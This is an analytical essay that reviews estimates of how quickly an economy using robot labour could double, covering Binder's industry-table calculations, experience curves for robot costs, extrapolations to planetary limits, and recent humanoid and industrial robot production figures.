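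Although the entries are in dollars, later price changes don't affect the result. A dollar's worth of steel at 2017 prices is a fixed quantity of steel, and the calculation estimates how many such quantities the economy can make. Wages are used only to measure how much work there is to replace. This removes the flaw in the payback calculation but makes the result somewhat less precise, because an industry that pays its workers twice as much is assigned twice as many robots, whether or not it needs them.

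The 2017 table doesn't include a robot industry, so Binder also has to approximate one. The estimate assumes that this industry buys a blend of what four others buy (weighted 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment) and needs the same equipment per dollar of output as car makers.

### What happens when robots cost more

Binder calculated growth for three labour costs and four levels of equipment use. "Full production" means plants run at capacity during their existing shifts. "Emergency" means they run day and night, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance. At the last level, they run 168 hours a week without stopping.

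| Equipment use | Free labour | $30,000 robot | Robots and computing ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 a year (1.1 years to double) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

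In the central case, with a $30,000 robot and emergency use, growth is 0.788 a year and the economy doubles in 10.6 months. Free robots would shorten this by less than a month. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4 percent of output and data centres for 0.5 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for construction and 17.1 percent for machinery. (The robot share is lower than in the toy economy partly because it is a share of all sales, including those between industries.)

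Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth significantly. The table only partly supports this. At emergency use, the increase cuts growth by about 42 percent and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. That matters little to Binder's main question, whether an automated economy would double in years or decades, but it matters a lot when estimating whether doubling would take one year or two.

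The row for current equipment use may also overstate how much work each robot can do. It counts each robot as four full-time employees, but a robot in a plant that closes at night cannot do that much. Such plants would need several times as many robots, so with a $30,000 robot the doubling time at current use is probably between 1.2 and 2.1 years.

Computing is more uncertain than the tenfold case suggests. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range around it spans a factor of 10,000. At the central value, a server with its share of the data centre costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. Those figures imply that it would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks, although the post gives about a week. A server that replaced only one worker would take about six years to pay for itself,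 and growth would be far slower than in the last column.

How intensively the economy uses its equipment affects growth more than whether robots cost $30,000 or nothing. Going from current use to emergency use raises growth by about 40 percent, and running equipment nonstop, 168 hours a week, more than doubles it. Faster wear would offset little of this gain. If all equipment wore out in proportion to its output, growth would be about 0.025 a year lower at emergency use and 0.09 lower at nonstop use.

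The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, using a coarser table of 45 industries. The United States came out at 0.54 a year, Germany was lowest at 0.39, and France reached 0.68. Binder set aside the higher figures for Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. He found no reliable figures for China, where many of today's humanoids are made, but he expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production uses more labour and less equipment.

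Two simpler estimates fall on either side of Binder's. Davidson and Hadshar's comparison of US factory output with factory capital gives a doubling time of about two years before adjustments. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that factories can usually double their capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that an economy able to manufacture its workers might therefore double every month or so. Binder's estimate is slower than Hanson's and also covers mines, power stations and roads, which have to grow along with the factories.

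### A cheap robot and a slow robot

A robot's price matters little in a whole economy, but its speed can matter a great deal. Suppose the robots in the toy economy work at half speed. If two of them can work side by side to keep the same machine busy, the economy needs $14 of robots instead of $7, and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to about 11.

If only one robot fits at each machine, a slow robot also slows the machine. The economy then needs twice as much machinery as well as twice as many robots, or $224 of equipment to produce $100 of goods a year. Wear takes $22.40 of that output, growth falls to 0.35 a year, and the economy takes two years to double. A robot that slows its machine therefore reduces growth more than one that costs ten times as much.

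The simple payback calculation gives the same result for both kinds of slow robot, since each earns half as much and takes twice as long to pay for itself. The difference between them would matter most in jobs such as loading a press or a welding machine, and least in construction or warehouses, where firms can usually add more robots.

### Mines, energy, delays and consumption

Binder adds several other costs to the central estimate. The table shows their combined effect at emergency use.

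| Added to the calculation | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More equipment for mining, and the cost of replacing fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays averaging 6 months for structures and 1 month for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots and computing reduce growth less than any other item. Consumption reduces it the most, but is also the least certain, because it depends on how much people prefer goods now to more goods later. Binder takes the value from a standard economic model and calls it an illustration.

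Metals would not slow growth much, because mining them takes up little of the economy's equipment. Copper is probably the bulk metal in shortest supply. Ores get poorer as miners use up the best deposits, and halving the metal content means processing twice as much rock. Binder expects mines to need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne when the economy has doubled and twice as much when it has grown fivefold. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

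Energy is a bigger problem. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil, so growth would eventually depend on other energy sources. At the costs expected in 2030, an economy run entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year, and one run on nuclear power at 0.50. Switching to solar would slow growth about as much as making robots and computing ten times as expensive. A reader pointed out, and Binder agreed, that four hours of storage would not keep factories running through the night, so a reliable solar economy might grow even more slowly.

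Robots also play a minor part in Binder's model of the transition from today's economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that making robots is not a significant constraint in that model compared with producing energy and raw materials.

### Factories designed for robots

All these results assume that robots take over factories designed for people and run them as people do. Later in the series, Binder drops that assumption and estimates that the economy could double in four to eight months. He still assumes only methods that industry uses now or has used in the past.

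The change he trusts most is to stop building and buying things that exist only because people work there, such as offices, canteens, payroll systems and drivers' cabs. The others are less certain:

- AI brings ordinary plants closer to the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, the most productive tenth of plants make at least 50 percent more than the average from the same inputs. Binder counts about a third of the spread between plants as something AI could close, and the effect on growth is modest.
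- Manufacturers build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because almost all of its working life comes when the economy has far outgrown it.
- Industries use more robots and less machinery, since robot labour costs so much less than human labour does now. Some could return to older methods. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more workers for each ton of steel than a modern one, but needed less equipment.

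| Methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing built or bought for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| All of the above except the older methods | 1.28 to 1.41 | 5.9 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods where they are cheaper, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 months |

These figures include construction delays, but they assume that builders match the fastest demonstrated speeds, permits take no time, and plants run day and night. The limits on how cheap and short-lived equipment could be are the weakest numbers, because Binder took them from the AI model Claude's estimates for each kind of equipment, which were made without data on how far engineers could go. Comparing production methods across seven decades is also difficult, and Binder could do it for only 97 of the 398 industries.

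The robot's price would probably matter more in a whole economy than in the earlier calculation, because part of the gain comes from replacing machinery with robots, which makes sense only while robot labour is very cheap. In one version of the model, half of the industries more than doubled their use of robots and computing. If robots cost $300,000, those industries would have less reason to switch, and the economy would lose part of that gain as well as paying more for its robots.

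### Would chips hold growth back?

Readers of the series questioned whether chip makers could keep up. One expected the most advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, perhaps after several doublings, because the industry is very complex and slow to expand, and more money might not speed it up much. Another thought the problem might be limited to the most advanced chips, and that production of simpler ones would be much easier to increase.

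Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a part of the economy's equipment to hold back an economy already organised for growth, even at pessimistic costs. He argued that such an economy could make up for long delays with a larger chip industry. The arithmetic supports this. At a growth rate of 0.79 a year, the economy grows almost fivefold in two years, so a chip plant that takes two years to come into use ties up almost five times as much money, relative to its eventual output, as one that opens at once. Data centres are only 0.5 percent of output, and even five times that share, 2.5 percent, would have little effect on the rest of the economy.

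In a later calculation, he gave each industry its own delay, with extra time for starting up chip plants and other difficult processes. Growth came to 0.68 a year, close to the 0.63 he had found with one delay for structures and another for equipment.

But this answers the objection only if money can buy more chip plants. Binder conceded that he had not looked at chips in detail, and that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The model also gives robots the average inputs of four broad industries, so a shortage of one special part, such as the precision reducers in a robot's joints, could stop production without showing up in the averages. Such shortages seem most likely in the early doublings, before the industries that make these parts have had time to grow.

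He also assumed that AI workers would need about as much computing as a human brain. He wrote that if they needed a thousand times more, the cost could slow growth a lot, though he would not expect the slowdown to last because computing costs keep falling.

### Who would buy the output?

Another reader questioned whether people would want enough goods to sustain an economy that doubled every month, which might require them to buy a car every other day. The reader argued that people produce things because somebody eventually wants them, so an economy under human control should grow no faster than human wants do.

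An economy growing at the maximum rate would make very few cars for households. Most of its output would be machinery, metals, energy and factories, used to make more of the same. Its owners would still need a reason to keep expanding. Binder argues that bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth is a little over three doublings, so unmet human wants could justify the first few doublings, but not endless growth. He argues that competition would drive growth beyond that, because a country or company that reinvested less would soon fall behind its rivals. He also expects new technology to have transformed production long before demand runs out.

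People may also decide against such growth, or regulate it. Vasco Grilo, sharing an episode about the series from the research group Forethought, wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. We can't determine that likelihood from a maximum growth rate, which assumes that people choose to reinvest. But the same approach can show how much growth would slow if they reinvested less. In Binder's essay, an economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months, and so does the flow of goods to people.

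## How falling costs would shorten later doublings

Most of the growth rates so far are based on constant costs, so every doubling takes as long as the one before. But most goods get cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience with them. If robots do too, the second doubling will be shorter than the first, and the third shorter still.

### The experience curve

Theodore Wright described this pattern in 1936. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he found that the cost of an aeroplane design fell as a power of the number already built, and he credited workers' growing experience and better tools. As a formula:

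c = c₁ × (Z/Z₁)^(−w)

Z is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, and c₁ is the unit cost when Z was Z₁. Each doubling of Z multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−w), so if w = 0.32, the cost falls by 20 percent. The cost halves after 1/w doublings, or about three in this case.

Todd assumes that the cost of a humanoid robot falls 20 percent each time production doubles. He uses the same figure for solar energy and calls it a reasonable middle point among estimates of 5 to 40 percent for other industries. He starts with 10,000 robots a year at $100,000 each and assumes that production grows a thousandfold, which is almost exactly ten doublings. Ten reductions of 20 percent would bring the cost down to 0.8^10, or 10.7 percent, of the original, which is about $10,700 per robot.

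| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 |
| 10% | $34,900 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 30% | $2,800 |
| 40% | $600 |

The ends of Todd's range differ by a factor of 100, so the $10,000 depends almost entirely on choosing the middle.

He also suggests that robots might eventually cost $1,000, because a humanoid uses only about a tenth as much material as a car. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. The 20 percent curve gives a similar figure, about $2,500, if production reaches the billion robots a year that he thinks people might want.

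### How many doublings halve a cost

Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data for robots, so they collect figures from other industries. Most come from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which covers 62 technologies. Others come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), and the figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest. The third column converts each figure into a fall per doubling.

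| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Fall per doubling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Nagy and colleagues |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Bloom and colleagues |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% | Bloom and colleagues |
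| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | Bloom and colleagues |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | ARK Invest |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) give this range some support. Of the 51 products in the paper, 41 took between one and five doublings of cumulative production to halve in cost. Transistors took 1.2 doublings, solar panels 2.6 and wind turbines 14. Many of the 51 are bulk chemicals, though, which have little in common with robots.

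The robot row is the weakest. Davidson and Hadshar note that ARK gives no raw data. In *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, Korus (2017) used the 50 percent curve to forecast that industrial robots would cost less than $11,000 by 2025 and that manufacturers would sell 3.4 million that year. Deloitte reports that sales have stayed at about 500,000 a year, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the cost of an industrial robot at $20,000 to $150,000. Lower sales mean fewer doublings, so the missed price target doesn't disprove the 50 percent figure. But Korus expected cheaper robots to create the demand, and that part of the forecast failed.

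The rows from Bloom and colleagues compare progress with research effort, whereas an experience curve compares cost with the number of units made. For computer chips, research effort grew by about 7 percent a year and cumulative production of transistors by almost 80 percent, so the same progress looks far steeper when plotted against research. The cost of a transistor fell by 44 percent per doubling of units made, compared with 97 percent per doubling of research effort.

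Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the difference in a footnote. They assume that robot research will double whenever the fleet does, since a larger fleet provides more data and more chances to experiment. That could happen, but someone would have to pay for the research, and owners who reinvest everything in new robots would have no money left for it.

### Experience or the passing of time

An experience curve helps with this forecast only if making more robots causes their cost to fall. Costs might instead fall over time as other industries make discoveries. Lower costs can also cause higher production, because cheaper products sell better.

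Past data rarely distinguish between these explanations, because production of most goods has grown at a fairly steady rate. Nagy and colleagues found that forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly better than forecasts based on the date. They point out that the two forecasts would differ if production suddenly sped up, and that their data contain too few such cases to tell which would be right. Production would speed up in this way during a robot boom.

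Isopropyl alcohol, one of the products in Lafond and colleagues' data, shows how misleading a fitted curve can be. Its cost fell by about 4 percent a year while cumulative production grew by about 2 percent a year. The curve therefore has the cost falling by 69 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, but a doubling at that pace takes 30 years. It would be very surprising if a company could cut its costs by two-thirds by doing those 30 years of production in one year.

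The best evidence comes from *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020), a study of the surge in American military production during the Second World War, when battlefield needs determined most orders. Production of one model of Ford armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, while the labour needed for each car kept falling. Across all its data, the paper attributes about half of the cost reductions to experience and half to the passing of time, with large differences between products.

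Experience lowers costs, but perhaps by less than the usual curves imply. If half of the fall in a typical curve came from the passage of time, halving the cost through experience alone would take six doublings instead of three.

### Endless doublings in under five years

Suppose that the first doubling takes a year, cost halves every three doublings, and growth speeds up in proportion as cost falls. The second doubling then takes 9.5 months, the third 7.6 and the fourth 6. Each takes 79 percent as long as the one before, and the lengths add up to a finite total:

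1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.50 + … = 1/(1 − 2^(−1/3)) ≈ 4.8 years

All the doublings after the first, however many there are, take 3.8 years together.

| Doublings that halve the cost | Length of the tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 hours | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 3 | 6.5 weeks | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
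| 10 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| Cost never falls | 1 year | 10 years | no limit |

No physical process can complete such a series. A fleet that started with 100,000 robots weighing 80 kilograms each would outweigh the Earth after 60 doublings, about two and a half minutes before the end of the 4.8 years.

The early doublings are more believable, but the calculation probably shortens them too much. Halving the cost doubles the growth rate only in the simple formula. In the equation that includes the cost of new factories, halving the cost of both robots and factories shortens the payback time by only about a third. At that rate, the whole series would take eight or nine years.

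### Extrapolating to 10^14 robots

Davidson and Hadshar also use the curve to estimate how fast robots could double by the time the fleet reached the largest size the Earth could support. They expect energy to set that limit. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10^17 watts to the Earth, and 5 percent of that could run 10^14 humanoids at 100 watts each, about what a human body uses. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, so the fleet could grow a billionfold, or by about 30 doublings.

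The paper starts from a doubling time of one year and applies three versions of the curve. The last two columns of the table use the same inputs without the paper's rounding.

| Case | Doublings that halve the cost | Final doubling time, as stated | Recalculated | Time to reach 10^14 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5 | a few days | 5.8 days | 7.6 years |
| Median | 3 | a few hours | 8.8 hours | 4.8 years |
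| Aggressive | 1 | less than a second | 0.03 seconds | 2.0 years |

Light travels about three-quarters of the Earth's diameter in 0.03 seconds, so an instruction to start building could not reach all the robots before they had to finish.

Energy is also a problem for the other two cases, though they look more reasonable. Making a kilogram of most materials takes at least a few to a few tens of megajoules, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the materials for the last 5 × 10^13 robots would take 4 × 10^22 joules. Producing them in 8.8 hours would take more than six times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even the conservative case would take 40 percent of that sunlight, before counting any factories.

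The aggressive case uses the same method as the other two, with one number changed. The method sets no limit on how fast robots can double, so a plausible answer such as "a few days" comes from the chosen number and from stopping at 10^14 robots. Small errors also grow with each doubling. The published inputs differ by a factor of five, but after 30 doublings the results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

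Davidson and Hadshar take their limit on doubling speed from animals. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. They use the extrapolation only to argue that robots could reach similar speeds before filling the Earth, not to predict doublings in a fraction of a second. The extrapolation shows that lack of room would not be the first obstacle, but it does not show that robots could physically double as fast as these animals.

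### What would flatten the curve

The cost of materials would eventually stop a robot's price from falling. The Boston Consulting Group expected this to happen to industrial robots, but Korus argued that 3D printing could delay it by cutting the material in them by up to 75 percent. For humanoids, the limit still looks distant, because raw metal and plastic are a tiny part of what Unitree buys. But the energy needed to make metals will not keep falling as production grows. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* reports that this ratio has barely changed in decades.

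Parts that are already mass-produced could slow the fall in cost much sooner. Binder points out that a humanoid uses parts similar to those of a car, such as motors, batteries and electronics. Manufacturers have already made so many of these that a few million robots would add little to their experience. If such parts made up half the cost of a $100,000 robot and stayed at today's prices, ten doublings would cut the robot's cost to $55,000 instead of $10,700.

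That example is probably too pessimistic. Todd estimates that a whole car costs around $10,000 to make, and a car weighs almost 20 times as much as a humanoid, so the car-like parts of a robot should not cost $50,000. *The Sub-10 Dollar Hourly Wage*, an analysis by the investment bank William Blair, attributes more than half of a humanoid's build cost to actuators and joints. Manufacturers have made few joints of this kind, so their cost could still fall a lot. A reader of Todd's post doubted that it would fall quickly, arguing that workers still build comparable precision machinery by hand and that moving it into mass production would take 20 years.

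Factory capital is the more serious obstacle. The toy economy described earlier has $15 of machinery for every dollar of robots and computing. The table shows that economy's doubling time after ten doublings, depending on what had become cheaper.

| What becomes cheaper | Doubling time after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.5 months |
| Robots and computing, halving every three doublings | 9.8 months |
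| The same, with machinery halving every ten doublings | 4.7 months |
| Everything, halving every three doublings | 4 weeks |

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of physical capital might have a less favourable curve and hold back growth, which they call a big uncertainty in their extrapolation.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* reports that the maximum growth rate of the US economy, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. Companies spent those seven decades replacing workers with machines, so each unit of output now takes more equipment. This trend might reverse once robot labour is cheap, but an estimate that applies the whole economy's past progress to factory capital assumes that it will.

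An experience curve also describes costs, not building times. With no delay, a fleet whose robots earn 2.4 times their price each year would need costs to fall 3.5-fold before it could double every month. With a six-month lag between paying for robots and putting them to work, costs would have to fall more than 200-fold. If costs halve every three doublings, that would take 23 doublings instead of about five. Builders would probably get faster too, but no one has measured a curve for building times.

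Better technology does not remove these limits entirely. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that even a solar power system designed to copy itself as fast as possible would need ten days to a month to double. On the three-doublings curve, the fleet would reach that speed after 11 to 16 doublings and could then grow no faster without a better energy source.

### Would better AI make the curve steeper?

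Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish machines that can copy themselves from machines that can improve themselves. Automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, and automating research would accelerate it further. Experience curves combine the two by treating improvement as a by-product of making more copies.

RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* claims that robots building robots will amplify the experience curve. Faster production would move the industry along the curve faster, but the cost would still fall by the same share with each doubling of cumulative production unless the robots also learned more from each unit they made.

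Full automation could even flatten the learning curve. *Starship Sails Propelled by Cost-Optimized Directed Energy* (2011) uses an engineering rule in which costs fall by up to 30 percent per doubling when people do much of the work, but don't fall at all when production is fully automated. The rule makes sense for machines that repeat a fixed program, but it is less convincing for AI that can study its own mistakes and redesign the process.

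In an online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note, one reader argued that superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings than people to halve costs, because it would learn faster and need fewer experiments. The reply was that faster learning would give a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, costs would drop sharply when it took over from people and then fall at the old rate. The fleet might reach a one-month doubling time at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion.

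The reader then asked whether ten-year-olds building robots would also reach the usual price after making ten times as many. The person replying thought the children might stop improving much sooner, or never make a working robot. The reader argued that the gap between more and less capable producers can therefore become extreme, and gave the example of modern engineers, who can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt because they understand the physics. The person replying agreed that such a gap could open if people reached a plateau and AI did not, but saw this as the same curve continuing for AI. They also accepted that AI might discover better ways of doing research, as people did with the scientific method, and that the gains could come gradually enough to look like a steeper curve.

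Whether AI brings a one-time gain in learning or a steeper learning curve makes little difference for the first few years. In the case where cost halves every three doublings, all the doublings after the first take a total of 3.8 years. If AI learns ten times as much from each robot but the slope stays the same, that total falls to about 1.9 years. If the curve becomes twice as steep, it falls to 1.7 years. But after ten doublings, the next takes 17 days with the one-time gain and less than 4 days with the steeper curve. The latter is already faster than a solar-powered economy could grow.

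## Checking the estimate against real robot production

Comparing an estimated doubling time with what factories make today gives very different answers depending on the kind of robot. Denain and Rivière give figures for five kinds, with doubling times based on production from 2022 to 2025:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
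| Quadrupeds (robot dogs and similar) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

The humanoid trend is a poor guide, though humanoids look like the natural comparison. Going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Demand from research and marketing could also run out long before sales reach a million. Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight, because hardly anyone has yet invested in automated production lines for humanoids. Extending it to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids, a figure they treat as much more speculative than the others.

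They trust the quadruped trend more because customers buy these robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Its doubling time of 10 months is close to the published estimates for self-building robots, although people, not robots, build the quadrupeds.

### Humanoid production in 2026

Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* that a Chinese industry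 committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone, but they give no growth rate.

| Who counted | Shipped, first half of 2026 | Growth in a year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 272% | 6.3 months |
| Counterpoint | 22,000 | nearly 300% | 6 months |
| IDC | 25,000 | 432% | 5 months |

The three doubling times agree fairly well because each firm compares its count with its own count for the year before. Mixing counts from different sources can distort the estimate. For example, combining Counterpoint's 16,000 for 2025 with the Chinese committee's 40,000 for half of 2026 gives a doubling time of under 4 months, while Counterpoint's own figures for the same periods give about 6 months.

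Growth may since have slowed. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted just over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, up from an average of 11,000 per quarter in the first half. At a steady growth rate, that would mean a doubling time of about 8 months. But one quarter is little evidence, and sales may be seasonal.

Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 new humanoids in those six months. Shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

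### Five million industrial robots

Industrial robots do real work, and there are far more of them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the fleet at 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. At that rate, the fleet doubles in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, up 11 percent, so sales have risen above the plateau of roughly 500,000 that Deloitte described. The federation expects slower growth from here, with 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, annual installations would double in about ten years.

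The same figures give a rough retirement rate. Factories installed 600,000 robots while the fleet grew by about 410,000, so owners must have retired around 190,000, or 4 percent of the fleet. The worked example of the growth formula assumed that a third of the robots wear out each year. Humanoids may never last as long as arms bolted to a factory floor, but the 4 percent rate suggests that a loss rate of one third a year is not inevitable.

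### Why these figures do not measure robots building robots

People still do most of the work of making both humanoids and industrial arms, so this is what Zaccone and colleagues call Direct growth.

A match between robot sales and an estimate can be misleading, because sales could double at the estimated rate without any robot having built another. IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 humanoids in 2025 and expects more than 510,000 in 2030, a doubling about every 12 months. The robot estimates give the same rate, but IDC attributes the growth to better hardware, more valuable uses and new business models.

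A better measure, which nobody publishes, would be the number of human hours that go into each robot, including hours at suppliers. If robots were replacing the workers, that number would fall towards zero while production kept growing.

Robots working on final assembly would be much weaker evidence. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* mentions that Tesla and Figure plan to have robots work on their production lines. But assembly takes little labour, and nearly all the difficulty is in the parts and the factories that make them. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run the assembly plants for 10 million humanoids a year, which is at most 24 hours of work per robot. A human-equal robot working 6,000 hours a year could therefore assemble 250 others in a year, and a fleet that needed only assembly would double in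 about a day.

### How fast production has grown in wartime

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would jump. Denain and Rivière looked at wars for examples of how fast factories can increase production when demand jumps. The doubling times in the last column follow from their growth figures.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
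|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Drones, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

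In the cases judged most comparable, the yearly production multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same factors to today's robots gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones. The 16-month figure is too short for arms. Their production now grows 1.09-fold a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.52-fold, a doubling time of nearly 20 months.

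Denain and Rivière label the drone row as first-person-view drones, the small ones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. But they also write that production of these went from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the row's growth of 32 percent. The row probably covers drones of all kinds, in which case it is weak evidence of how fast a new weapon can spread.

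Robots that could replace manual workers might attract far more money than any product in the table. On the other hand, wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products, and even with government money, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing. Still, factories run by people have repeatedly doubled their output in a year or less, so a one-year doubling time has precedent for the early years, though sustaining it for a decade would be new.

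### The parts that would run out first

More factories would not help without parts. Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply if all of it went to humanoids:

| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that bear weight, such as the thighs | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
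| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Their humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and manufacturers make about 3 million a year, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, and the supply of about 2 million sets the same limit. Other industries will keep buying these parts, so the real limits are lower. The figures for screws, sensors and motors may be too low, because manufacturers publish little about these parts.

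At 50,000 humanoids a year, roughly the rate for 2026, production could double a little over three times before reaching the first limit. Doubling the supply of reducers would then allow only one more doubling before strain wave reducers, sensors and encoders ran short. Cameras, batteries and wiring would not limit production.

The robot in this calculation has simple hands and uses 22 precision reducers. Denain and Rivière think more dexterous designs could need three times as many. If all the extra ones were small strain wave reducers for the fingers, current output would support only about 210,000 robots a year. They doubt this would matter much at first, because warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity and good software has often made up for simple grippers.

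### Production by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on parts and factories in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. Manufacturers spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth. By the end of 2030, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making more than 15 million a year would take unusual luck, especially with reducers, and would probably require robots with simple hands.

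The wartime growth rates alone gave an estimate of 10 to 30 million. The lower range seems more believable because it takes the parts into account. It is three to twenty times IDC's forecast for 2030, mainly because IDC does not assume a sudden leap in what robots can do.

The range applies to an expansion run by ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up the expansion eventually, but only after the first few waves of production. The range can therefore serve as a baseline. Anyone who estimates that 100 million human-equal robots will be in factories three years after a breakthrough has to explain how enough reducers could be made by then.

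### Converting car plants

Shulman and Todd think robot production could go much higher if the car industry's capacity were used to make robots. Todd gives the more explicit calculation. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total at 1,500 kilograms each. The same mass would make 1.7 billion humanoids a year at about 80 kilograms each. Todd assumes that half of the capacity is lost in the conversion, which leaves about 840 million robots a year, or roughly a billion. He thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years.

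Shulman told Patel that the industry makes over 60 million cars a year, and estimated that it could make a billion robots a year if converted. At Todd's weights, that estimate holds only if the conversion loses almost no production capacity.

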